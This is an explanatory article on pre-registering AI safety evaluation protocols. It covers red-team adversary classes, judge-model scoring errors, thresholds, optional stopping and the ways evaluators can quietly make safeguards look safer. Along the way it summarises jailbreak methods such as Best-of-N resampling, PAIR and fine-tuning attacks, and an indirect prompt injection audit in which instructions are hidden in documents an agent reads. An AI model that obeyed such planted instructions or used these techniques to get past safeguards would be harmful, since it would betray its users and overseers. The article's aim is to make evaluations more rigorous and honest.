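# Pre-registration of AI safety evaluation protocols

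## What pre-registration is and the problem it addresses

Pre-registration means fixing how a study will run, and which results will count as success, before anyone sees the results. The researcher files the written plan where others can check it later. The practice comes from drug trials and psychology, and researchers now propose it for tests of AI systems. For these tests, the plan is the evaluation's protocol, which specifies the system under test, the attackers, the number of attempts they get, the scoring rule, the threshold for passing, and the analysis.

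### Safety evaluations, red teams and privacy evaluations

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Some use the same fixed set of questions for every model. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on these tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

A red team is a group of people, or a set of automated systems, that plays the part of an adversary and searches for ways to make an AI system fail. A typical attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safety restrictions. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, but this freedom makes its results hard to compare. Bengio and colleagues report that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the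 outcome significantly. Two honest teams could therefore report quite different figures for the same model. Finding no flaws also doesn't show that the risk is low, because red teams with too little access or too few resources often miss them.

A privacy evaluation tests what a model reveals about the people whose records are in its training data. In one common method, membership inference, an attacker who holds a record, such as a patient's discharge letter, tries to tell whether the training data contained it. Here too, the result depends on how much the attacker knows and how often they may query the model. Developers publish little on the subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) scored developers' reporting on their own systems, and privacy scored near zero.

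Red-team results are usually summarized as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the scoring rule counts as successful. The developer wants this rate to be low.

### Who gains from a good result

The company that develops an AI system is very often also its evaluator. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this a structural conflict of interest, because the company that must judge whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it. They describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. Narrowing the scope is an easy way to improve a result, because a system tested against fewer kinds of attacker has fewer ways to fail.

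*PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, lists several ways a developer can make its system look better than it is without readers noticing. The developer can report only the benchmarks on which the system does well, test it on data it saw in training, compare it with rivals only where the comparison is flattering, or pick the most favourable metric. The paper also examines recent system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, from some of the largest companies. The cards gave very little information about why the developer had chosen those benchmarks or whether it had run others without reporting them, so readers can't easily tell whether the published results are representative.

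Bringing in an outside evaluator helps, but less than one might expect. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that the leading developers still largely decide what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew control their own methods and conclusions. It kept a right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential material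 and does not seek to approve the full text.

The following month OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In many cases the company approves the members of the research teams and can choose which staff they speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the partners credible but also found that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

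The other difficulty is money. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, states that evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings. That seems a sensible minimum, but evaluators would still have an interest in being hired again, as any contractor does.

### Where pre-registration came from

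Medicine had the same problem earlier, because the company that pays for a drug trial often also sells the drug. Companies could leave unfavorable trials unpublished. Published trials could still involve outcome switching, in which investigators change what the trial measures after it has begun, sometimes after looking at the data.

The protocol for one trial of the antidepressant paroxetine named eight outcomes, two primary and six secondary, and the drug did no better than a placebo on any of them. After the first analysis, the investigators added new secondary measures, of which four favoured the drug and fifteen did not. The drug's maker used the trial for years to market it for children and teenagers.

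In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had entered it in a public registry by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005, with a short grace period for those already under way. A registry entry had to state the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcome measures, who could take part and how many people the investigators planned to enrol.

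The rule lets anyone see when a registered trial goes unpublished and compare the published outcomes with the promised ones. The editors expected sponsors to complain that registration would cause delay and reveal their plans to competitors, but argued that the gain in public confidence was worth it. Two decades later, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, treats registration before any participant is assigned to a group as a minimum requirement.

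Psychologists adopted pre-registration out of a slightly different worry, about what researchers do with data once they have it. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole et al., 2017) defines it as committing to the steps of an analysis without advance knowledge of the outcomes. The paper gives the example of a researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, finds a benefit on one, and decides that this was the relevant one all along.

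Suppose a researcher measures five outcomes of a treatment that does nothing, and each outcome has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the five shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty outcomes it is about 64%. A reader who sees only an outcome that showed a benefit will think the risk of a false alarm was 5%.

An analysis is confirmatory if the researcher specified it before seeing the data, and exploratory if the data helped to shape it. The calculation may be identical in both cases, so a dated record is useful because nobody can tell from the result when the researcher chose the analysis. The researcher may need the record as much as the reader does, since people misremember what they expected. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that researchers can present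 an exploratory finding as confirmatory without intending to, and that this leads to overconfidence whether or not it is intentional.

Exploratory analysis is legitimate, and many discoveries start with it. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes the aim as distinguishing exploratory from confirmatory analyses. Some critics argue that pre-registration is unnecessary because a careful reader can spot circular reasoning in an argument, regardless of when the researcher thought of it. That may be true when the reader has all the data, but it is much less convincing when the evaluator can withhold some of it.

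A red team that stumbles on a new jailbreak has made an exploratory finding, which needs no registration because others with access to the model can try the attack again. A claim that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time does need it, because the figure depends on which attempts the team counted and which it left out. Carro and colleagues argue that even a red team should aim to estimate risk, including both the probability and the impact of the problems it finds, rather than collect as many problems as it can. On that view, much red-teaming produces claims of the kind that pre-registration protects.

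*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concerns p-hacking, the habit of trying analyses until one gives the wanted answer. On 25 March 2026, the researchers registered their datasets, 11 configurations, the rules for excluding outputs, the thresholds for what would count as hacking, and a rule for which future models would qualify. They then tested six models that did not exist when they registered the plan, so they could not have seen the results beforehand.

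### The four commitments

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, already includes a step in which the evaluator publicly registers or commits to a protocol before the run, with its methods and decision criteria. For red-teaming and privacy evaluation, the practice can be broken down into four commitments by the evaluator:

1. The evaluator publishes a content hash of the protocol, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that nobody can rewrite the plan to suit the results and present the new version as the original.
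2. The evaluator posts the protocol publicly with a timestamp from an independent third party, which prevents anyone from writing a plan after the results and backdating it.
3. The evaluator discloses every deviation, meaning any difference between the registered protocol and what it actually did, so that a convenient change to the scoring or the number of attempts cannot pass unnoticed.
4. The evaluator never drops an adversary class from the verdict once the results are in, which prevents it from removing the attackers who succeeded.

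An adversary class is a group of attackers defined by their goal, knowledge, access, budget and ability to adapt. A post-hoc exclusion occurs when evaluators leave a class, an attack or a run out of the verdict after they know its result.

The fourth commitment, the rule on adversary classes, is stricter than ordinary pre-registration. Carro and colleagues stress that pre-registration normally lets researchers depart from their plan as long as they disclose the change. This rule forbids one particular departure even if the evaluator discloses it.

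### A running example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer has built a safeguard that should make its model refuse dangerous requests. The developer claims that attacks on the safeguard succeed less than 5% of the time, so 5% is the pass threshold. Four classes of adversary make 200 attempts each. Novices send a single message and give up. Persistent users keep a conversation going over many turns. The third class uses software that searches automatically for inputs that work. The fourth class can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data.

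| Adversary class | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message novices | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Persistent multi-turn users | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Automated search | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Attackers who can fine-tune | 200 | 38 | 19% |
| All four classes | 800 | 54 | 6.75% |
| First three classes only | 600 | 16 | 2.7% |

The rate across all 800 attempts is 6.75%, so the safeguard fails, but excluding the fine-tuning attackers lowers the rate to 2.7%, and the safeguard passes. The developer could truthfully report either figure, because "attacks" in the original claim could mean attacks from all four classes or only those an ordinary customer could mount.

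The developer could reasonably argue that few customers have fine-tuning access, or that a model retrained by someone else is not quite the product it sells. A critic could reasonably reply that fine-tuning attackers exist wherever the developer offers fine-tuning, and that they account for 38 of the 54 successes. If the developer had restricted the test to the first three classes from the start and said so, 2.7% would be an honest answer to a narrower question.

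Problems arise when the developer decides whether to count the fine-tuning attempts after seeing the table. If only two of the 200 attempts had succeeded, the developer would have had every reason to include them, since the pooled rate would have been 18 of 800, or 2.25%, and the developer could have claimed that the safeguard withstands even fine-tuning. With 38 successes, the developer leaves them out and reports 2.7%. The verdict is "pass" in both cases, so the fine-tuning attempts could not have changed it. Someone who reads only the final report, with its 16 successes in 600 attempts, cannot tell this test from one that had only three classes from the start.

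## Pass thresholds and scoring rules fixed in advance

In the running example, leaving out the fine-tuning attackers turned a fail into a pass. The rule against dropping an adversary class prevents this, but a developer can get the same effect with all four classes included if it chooses some detail of the scoring or analysis after seeing the results. The simplest such detail is the threshold. The pooled rate was 6.75%, so the safeguard fails with a 5% threshold and passes with a 7% one. A developer that never wrote down the 5% threshold could say it had meant 7% all along.

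The table below applies seven such choices to the example and adds a few more invented details. The threshold is 5% in every row except the first.

| Choice left open | A version that passes | A version that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Pooled rate of 6.75%, threshold of 7% | Pooled rate of 6.75%, threshold of 5% |
| Scoring rule or judge | A judge that misses 24 of the 54 successes: 3.75% pooled | A judge that finds all 54: 6.75% pooled |
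| Pooled or per-class rates | An average that reflects how common each attacker is: 1.85% | Fine-tuning attackers alone: 19% |
| Estimate or upper bound | Automated search, estimate: 4% | Automated search, 95% upper bound: about 7% |
| Number of attempts | Automated search, one try per request: 4% | Automated search, ten tries per request: about 34% |
| Stopping time | Automated search after 200 attempts: 4% | Automated search after 120 attempts, if all 8 successes came early: 6.7% |
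| Failed runs | 50 crashed runs count as unsuccessful attacks: 8 of 200, or 4% | The evaluator leaves the crashed runs out: 8 of 150, or 5.3% |

Seven choices with two options each allow 128 analyses of the same test. Most of these analyses are defensible, including most of those that pass, and a developer who chooses among them after seeing the counts will usually find one that passes.

### Pooled rates and upper bounds

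A pooled rate depends on the mix of attackers. The 6.75% figure weights the four classes equally only because each made 200 attempts. Suppose the developer expects 70% of real attacks to come from novices, 20% from persistent users, 9% from automated search and 1% from people who fine-tune the model. The weighted rate is then 0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 3% + 0.09 × 4% + 0.01 × 19%, or 1.85%.

Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, separates the mix that defines the quantity of interest from the mix that the evaluator samples. The first can come from usage logs or a policy decision, but the evaluator has to specify it beforehand. Hait also gives a reason to pool groups. If an evaluator keeps a separate guarantee for each group and then adds the groups up, the margin of error on the total grows by a factor of at least the square root of the number of groups. With four equal classes it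 at least doubles, and offsetting that takes roughly four times as many attempts. Pooling is therefore efficient when the average is what matters. For a safeguard against dangerous requests, the average often isn't what matters, since a 1.85% average is not reassuring if anyone with fine-tuning access gets through 19% of the time.

Whether the threshold applies to the estimate or to an upper bound matters just as much. Automated search succeeded in 8 of 200 attempts, an estimated rate of 4%, but a somewhat higher true rate could easily have produced only eight successes. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate at which eight or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time, here about 7.1%. If the developer must show that the upper bound is below 5%, automated search fails, and so do the persistent users, whose estimate is 3% and whose upper bound is about 5.8%. Only the novices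 pass, with an upper bound of 3.1%.

This rule is strict. With 200 attempts, a class can have at most four successes, and a class with a true rate of 2%, well below the 5% threshold, will pass only 63% of the time. The rule based on the estimate is too lenient. A class with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass about 45% of the time, compared with 2.6% under the rule based on the bound. Someone has to decide how to divide these risks between the developer and the public, and the developer shouldn't make that decision after learning which rule it needs in order to pass.

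### What counts as a success

Evaluators often leave the scoring to a judge model, a language model that reads each reply and decides whether the attack worked. Judges make errors in both directions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the effect. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

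expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When real successes are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, a class with a true rate of 3% will show a measured rate of 0.9 × 3% + 0.03 × 97%, or 5.6%. The class will fail, even though more than half of its recorded successes are false. A judge that never raises a false alarm but misses half the successes would turn a true rate of 8% into a measured rate of 4%, which would pass.

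Reporting the judge's overall accuracy doesn't solve this. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false positives on the first system and mostly false negatives on the second.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors are common. The researchers compared four judges with human labels on replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the judges often did little better than chance. The Best-of-N attack keeps resampling a prompt with small random changes, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest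 afterwards. But the human annotators saw only replies that another judge had already flagged. These are probably harder to score than ordinary replies, and the study cannot show how many successes the judges missed.

Evaluators also have to specify whether they count success per try or over several tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 4% per try, automated search would break about 34% of requests within ten tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%, had mixed the two ways of counting. The method with the higher rate had 392 replies per request to choose from, and the other had one. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once 98% of the time. The researchers then sent plain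 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to one of the safest models in another published study. By sampling 50 replies to each request at a high randomness setting, they reached a success rate of 83%.

They add that evaluators often cannot correct such problems afterwards without very detailed logs of the experiment. So even an evaluator whom everyone trusts has a practical reason to settle the scoring early.

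### Repeated tests and optional stopping

Repeating a whole test carries the same risk as measuring several outcomes in one study. If a test wrongly passes an unacceptable system 5% of the time, the chance of at least one pass in k independent tests is 1 − 0.95^k, or about 40% for ten. The chance is usually lower when tests reuse the same prompts, because they are not independent, but reporting only the best of ten results still makes a wrongful pass much more likely than running one test.

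Optional stopping, which means deciding when to end a test based on the results so far, has a similar effect within a single test. If a class has a true rate of 7% and passes when the observed rate is below 5%, one check after 100 attempts passes it about 16% of the time. If the developer instead checks after every 20 of those attempts and stops at the first rate below 5%, the chance of a pass rises to about 40%, even though no scores are altered. The observed rate varies most when there are few attempts, and each check is another chance for it to be below 5%.

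An ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed beforehand, so its error guarantee doesn't hold if an evaluator checks after 100, 500 and 1,000 trials and decides each time whether to continue. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials in advance. An evaluator who wants to look early can register a few planned looks and divide the permitted error among them, or use a bound that remains valid however often anyone looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, gives a simple bound of the second kind. It divides the total permitted error δ among all possible looks, allotting 6δ/(π²n²) to the look after trial n. These shares add up to δ, so the evaluator may stop at any look.

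This freedom widens the margin. With δ at 5%, the margin after 200 attempts is about 19 percentage points either way, compared with just under 10 for the same kind of bound at a single planned look. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a tighter formula that reduces the margin to about 12 points. With either formula, a class could not pass at a 5% threshold after 200 attempts, even if every attack failed. A couple of planned looks work much better for a small test in which successes are rare.

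*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a developer who keeps testing until new kinds of failure have become rare. The developer first chooses a tolerable probability that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, and a permitted chance of error. It can then check an upper bound on the actual probability after every session and stop once the bound falls below the chosen level. On records of real coding sessions, the bound was tighter than a standard estimate with a simple correction for repeated checks.

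Unlike the running example, this method tests whether new failures are still turning up. A safeguard could therefore satisfy it despite having one well-known weakness that can be exploited in 19% of attempts. A protocol that uses this stopping rule still needs a separate limit on the failures that the evaluator already knows about.

### How much scoring choices matter in practice

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, one of the larger pre-registered studies of AI safety tests, Gringras (2026) examined whether scaffolds change how safely models behave. A scaffold is software that wraps around a model, for example to split up its tasks or give it tools. Before collecting data, Gringras registered his hypotheses, scoring rubrics, statistical model and the margin within which he would treat two results as equivalent.

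He gave 2,617 test items to six models in four set-ups. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it reasoned in steps with simple tools, and in the third, a second copy of the model criticised its answer. The fourth, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered them separately and combined the answers. The items covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user's opinions) and whether models refuse the right requests. He analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 records.

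Models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly and 68.6% under a map-reduce scaffold. Gringras repeated the comparison with 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers, and the drop was statistically significant in all of them. The other two scaffolds lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, and the difference was significant in 12 of the 18 combinations for the tool-using scaffold and 15 for the critic. A change of analysis may therefore alter a result near the threshold, even though large effects can survive it.

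The choice of scorer made a bigger difference. For the refusal items Gringras had registered a judge model, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two scorers agreed only weakly over 11,622 replies, with a kappa of 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. He then compared five exploratory findings under both methods:

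| Finding | Keyword scorer | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in a measure of exact agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Harmful information leaking through sub-tasks | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Types of safety behaviour across models | Three distinct types | Distinct only on clear-cut requests |

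Only the first finding stayed largely the same. By Gringras's count, the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated the other four.

The judge model isn't a gold standard either. A second judge agreed with it closely on a larger sample (kappa 0.86), but another agreed only moderately on 50 replies (0.49), and even judges that agree can share mistakes. The comparison does show that two plausible scorers can give opposite answers on the same replies. The registration was useful here because it named the judge, so readers could see that the earlier version had departed from it.

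Other choices on the list also affected the results. On the multiple-choice items, Gringras found that the tool-using scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety rate by 1.6 points if he counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if he excluded them. Pooling the models hid larger differences. Map-reduce changed resistance to sycophancy by only 0.4 points on average, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

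A scoring rule fixed in advance can still be wrong. In a side experiment, Gringras's code counted the pronoun "I" as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, which inflated the gap between two software frameworks to 48 points. He found the bug by reading the raw replies, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. Evaluators should therefore test a scorer on practice replies before registering it.

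### A decision rule for the example

The developer in the running example could register the following decision rule:

1. The claim is that fewer than 5% of attempts succeed in each of the four adversary classes. A class with a true rate of 5% or more is unacceptable.
2. One attempt is one complete attack from a fresh start, on a request drawn at random from a registered list. A whole conversation counts as one attempt, and so does one run of the search software within a fixed limit of queries.
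3. Two people read every reply without knowing the running totals. They record a success if the reply gives usable help with the dangerous request, under a written definition with examples. A third person settles disagreements.
4. The evaluator repeats a crashed run once. If it crashes again, it counts as a success, so the developer gains nothing from runs that break.
5. The evaluator looks at the totals after 200 attempts in every class and applies the limits below. If no class has failed and at least one is inconclusive, the evaluator runs 400 more attempts in each inconclusive class and looks once more. Testing then ends.
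6. The safeguard passes only if all four classes pass, and fails if any class fails. Any other outcome is inconclusive, and the developer may not call it a pass.

| Attempts in the class | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0–4 successes | 5–16 | 17 or more |
| 600 in total | 0–19 successes | 20–41 | 42 or more |

The limits are calculated from the binomial distribution, assuming that attempts are independent. A class with a true rate of 5% has a 2.6% chance of four or fewer successes in 200 attempts and a 1.9% chance of 19 or fewer in 600. These add up to less than 5%, so the risk of a wrong pass stays below 5% even with the second look. The limits for failing are calculated the same way, but using the chance of a given number of successes or more.

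*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* uses the same three-way structure: stop if the whole margin of error is on the acceptable side of the limit, stop if it is all on the other side, and otherwise keep sampling. The middle band separates a class that looks dangerous from one that the evaluator has not tested enough. In the example, the novices pass with 2 successes, the persistent users and automated search are inconclusive with 6 and 8, and the fine-tuning attackers fail with 38. Because the fine-tuning attackers fail, the safeguard fails without further sampling.

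Each of the four classes can be tested at the full 5% risk of a wrong pass, because a safeguard must pass all four. The 5% would have to be divided by four if passing any one class were enough. An unacceptable safeguard has at least one unacceptable class, and that class passes less than 5% of the time, so the safeguard does too. Statisticians call this the intersection–union principle, and Hait applies it to continuous monitoring of several target populations.

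Requiring a pass in all four classes makes good systems more likely to fail. If every class had a true rate of 2%, the safeguard would pass all four at the first look only about 16% of the time. The second look raises that to more than 90%, so the developer has good reason to plan for it.

### Giving reasons for the threshold

Fixing a threshold such as 5% in advance does not justify the number or prevent it from being too lax. Early thresholds for AI systems are often round numbers with little justification. A developer that has privately attacked its model a few hundred times knows roughly what the rates will be, and can register a threshold that it expects to meet.

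Fixing a pass threshold in advance has some value even if the threshold is arbitrary, because the developer cannot move it once the results are in. But the developer also has to argue that a system just below the threshold would be safe enough to release. The protocol should therefore include the reasons for the threshold and the results of any earlier tests the developer had seen when choosing it.

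At the 5% success rate in the example, an attacker who can try fourteen times has a better than even chance of getting through. The developer might reply that it closes an account after three suspicious attempts, which limits the chance to about 14%. This is a real justification, but critics can ask how reliably the developer spots suspicious attempts, or point out that a banned attacker can open another account. If they are right, the threshold should be lower, whatever the test result.

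*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes risk models, which trace how a particular capability could lead to harm, and capability thresholds that correspond to those routes. AISI, which tests advanced models, aims to define in advance which evaluation results would put a system above each threshold, though it presents this as a long-term ambition. Its staff already write and approve the scoring protocols, the analysis plan and the expected form of the headline claims before they begin work on a model. They leave the final prompts and settings open because they have to tune those on the model itself.

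The reasons for a threshold can be simple. Gringras treated differences within two percentage points as equivalent because he thought two points was the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. He also named margins of one, three and five points as checks. Other researchers may dispute that judgement, but they can see whether a different margin would change the conclusion. Developers can let readers do the same by publishing the counts for every class.

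Thresholds will also change as evaluators learn more. AISI expects its evaluation results and risk models to inform each other. Changing a threshold is compatible with pre-registration as long as the new one applies only to later tests. If the developer decides after seeing 6.75% that 7% would have been a reasonable limit, it can register 7% for the next evaluation and explain why, but the safeguard still fails the current one.

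## Adversary classes fixed in advance

The decision rule in the running example requires all four adversary classes to pass, so a developer could still turn a fail into a pass by redefining or removing a class after the test. To prevent this, the protocol has to describe each class precisely enough for an outsider to notice a change. "Persistent users" is too vague on its own, because it covers both people who give up after five messages and people who keep going for a week.

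### What defines a class

All four adversary classes in the example share the goal of getting usable help with a dangerous request. They differ in the other features that define a class: knowledge, access, budget and way of adapting. The table lists these, again with invented details.

| Class | Knowledge of the safeguard | Access | Budget for one attempt | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message novices | None | Public chat | One message | None |
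| Persistent multi-turn users | None at the start | Public chat | 30 messages | Rephrase by hand after each refusal |
| Automated search | Its published description | Programming interface, text replies only | 500 queries | Software revises the input after each reply |
| Attackers who can fine-tune | Its published description | Fine-tuning service and programming interface | 1,000 training examples, then 20 queries | Choose training examples that weaken the safeguard |

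Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of attacker access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. White-box attackers can inspect everything inside the model, including its parameters. At the other two levels, both black-box, attackers can only send inputs, and they see either the scores the model gives to possible outputs or just the finished text. Fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels, because the attacker changes the model.

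*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) makes the attacker's budget part of the measurement. It limits the number of strategies an attacker can try and the number of turns for each, then estimates the probability that the attacker succeeds before the budget runs out.

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses, and a protocol should make clear which one applies. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, uses it for attackers who know the defence and design their attacks to evade it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses it for attackers who watch the outcome of each attempt and revise the next one. The persistent users in the example are adaptive only in the second sense, while the search software is adaptive in both.

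A class is broader than a single attack. Novices, persistent users and search software can all use role-play, for example, and a developer that blocks role-play has not dealt with any of these groups. A class is also broader than a prompt set, which only lists inputs that some attackers once wrote, often against a different model. The protocol should also fix harm categories, such as fraud or weapons, which describe what an attacker wants help with. One class may pursue several. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge the others.

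### How a class disappears after the test

The most direct way to exclude an adversary class after seeing the results is to call it unrealistic, for example because hardly anyone would pay for fine-tuning just to get a dangerous answer. This may well be true, but the developer knew as much about the price of fine-tuning when it wrote the list and could have left the class out then.

The developer can instead move the class out of scope by treating a fine-tuned model as a different product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which set out the protections its models needed at each level of capability, addressed fine-tuning in advance, warning in a footnote that red-team tests might be difficult or impossible to pass if untrusted users had unmoderated access to it.

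On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the scope of one standard in the same policy. The standard covered the theft of model weights, the files that hold a trained model. It applied to attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, and excluded others, such as state programmes that specifically target the company. The only insiders it had excluded before the change were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, defined as staff who had access to systems that process the weights or could request it.

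Anthropic argued that the weapons risk addressed by the standard depended on many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees were in a position to steal the weights. It put the standard into effect that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A critic could find the timing suspicious, and the public record does not show what Anthropic knew by then about its defences against such insiders. But Anthropic dated and explained the change, so critics can at least argue about it. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 but still lists the change in the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026).

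A weighted average includes every adversary class but can hide the result for any one of them, as the 1.85% rate did for the fine-tuning attackers. Drug trials have a similar problem with composite endpoints, which combine several outcomes into one. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the example of a kidney trial whose composite endpoint was a doubling of a blood marker, kidney failure or death. The doubling made up 52% of the first events. A drug could improve such a composite mainly by reducing the least serious outcome, or even while making the most serious one worse. The FDA therefore wants reports to include the results for each component.

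A developer can also keep a class on the list but test it less. If the developer runs only 20 fine-tuning attempts instead of 200, about four will succeed, and the pooled rate over all classes will be 20 of 620, or 3.2%. A separate limit for each class prevents this, because 20 attempts are too few for a pass. The developer could still reduce the effort within each attempt. Attackers with 50 training examples instead of 1,000 might succeed only rarely, and the report would still show 200 attempts.

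Evaluators sometimes reduce effort for innocent reasons, such as running out of time or computing power. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) had registered a test with PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts aimed at another. The plan was to run 100 prompts with 100 iterations each, but the actual test ran 30 prompts with 20 iterations each, which reduced the total from 10,000 iterations to 600. The paper discloses this and other cuts and tells readers to treat the results as exploratory.

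### Crashed runs and attacks that never arrive

The loss of an adversary class from an evaluation is hardest to notice when broken runs cause it. Suppose the fine-tuning software crashes in 160 of 200 attempts and 8 of the 40 completed attacks succeed. The success rate among completed attacks is 20%. If the developer counts the crashes as failed attacks, the rate is 8 of 200, or 4%, and the risk from that class looks acceptable.

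The developer could point out that counting crashes as failures is a common convention. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) can analyse biological data, does this to penalise models that crash. The convention is cautious in a capability test because it lowers the model's score. In an attack test, it favours the developer, who wants a low score.

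Crashes can affect many trials. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports agent tests in which infrastructure failures accounted for about 27% of trials. The researchers removed these before analysing the rest, but they kept runs that had timed out and graded whatever the agent had done so far. Of the timed-out runs, 11.8% passed. An attack that runs out of time may also have succeeded already, so evaluators should score it instead of assuming that it failed.

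An attack can also fail to reach the system without any crash. Shaw audited a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that an agent will read. Because of a mismatch in how the test specified locations, 39 of the 43 hidden instructions never appeared in anything the agent read. The software gave no warning and counted all 43 as attacks.

Such a fault would tend to make the agent look safer than it was, but the test also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, even if the agent was just doing the user's legitimate task. An open model's reported attack success rate fell from 62.8% to 0% once Shaw corrected the faults, although the model read the hidden instructions in 41 of the 43 attacks. His new software won't start if an instruction's location doesn't exist, if the agent would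 never read the instruction, or if the success condition could never be met. A protocol can require similar checks before the first counted attempt.

Evaluators should also report coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs (99.47%) in one set of experiments and did not treat the missing 11 as refusals. In the fine-tuning example, coverage is 20%, and reporting it would warn readers that the 4% rate means little.

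### The rule

The fourth commitment can now be stated precisely:

1. Before testing begins, the protocol lists every adversary class with its goal, knowledge, access, budget and way of adapting.
2. The report gives the planned attempts, completed attempts and successes for each registered class separately.
3. Each class counts towards the verdict in the way the protocol specifies, whatever its result.
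4. The evaluator may add classes later but must label them as additions. An added class cannot replace a registered one or turn a fail into a pass.
5. A class that the evaluator could not test appears in the report as untested. The developer may not claim a pass against all listed attackers while any class is untested.

The third point allows a protocol to include a class for information only, so that its result never affects the verdict. A developer could abuse this by putting all the difficult attackers in that category, but it would have to do so publicly and before knowing the results.

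The fifth point needs a rule for crashes. The decision rule in the example counts a run that crashes twice as a success for the adversary. This is reasonable for a handful of runs, but 160 such crashes would fail the safeguard because of the evaluator's own software. The protocol could treat a class as untested if fewer than 95% of its runs finish, unless the completed runs already contain the 17 successes that mean a fail. Without that exception, a few more crashes could change a fail to untested, which would benefit the developer.

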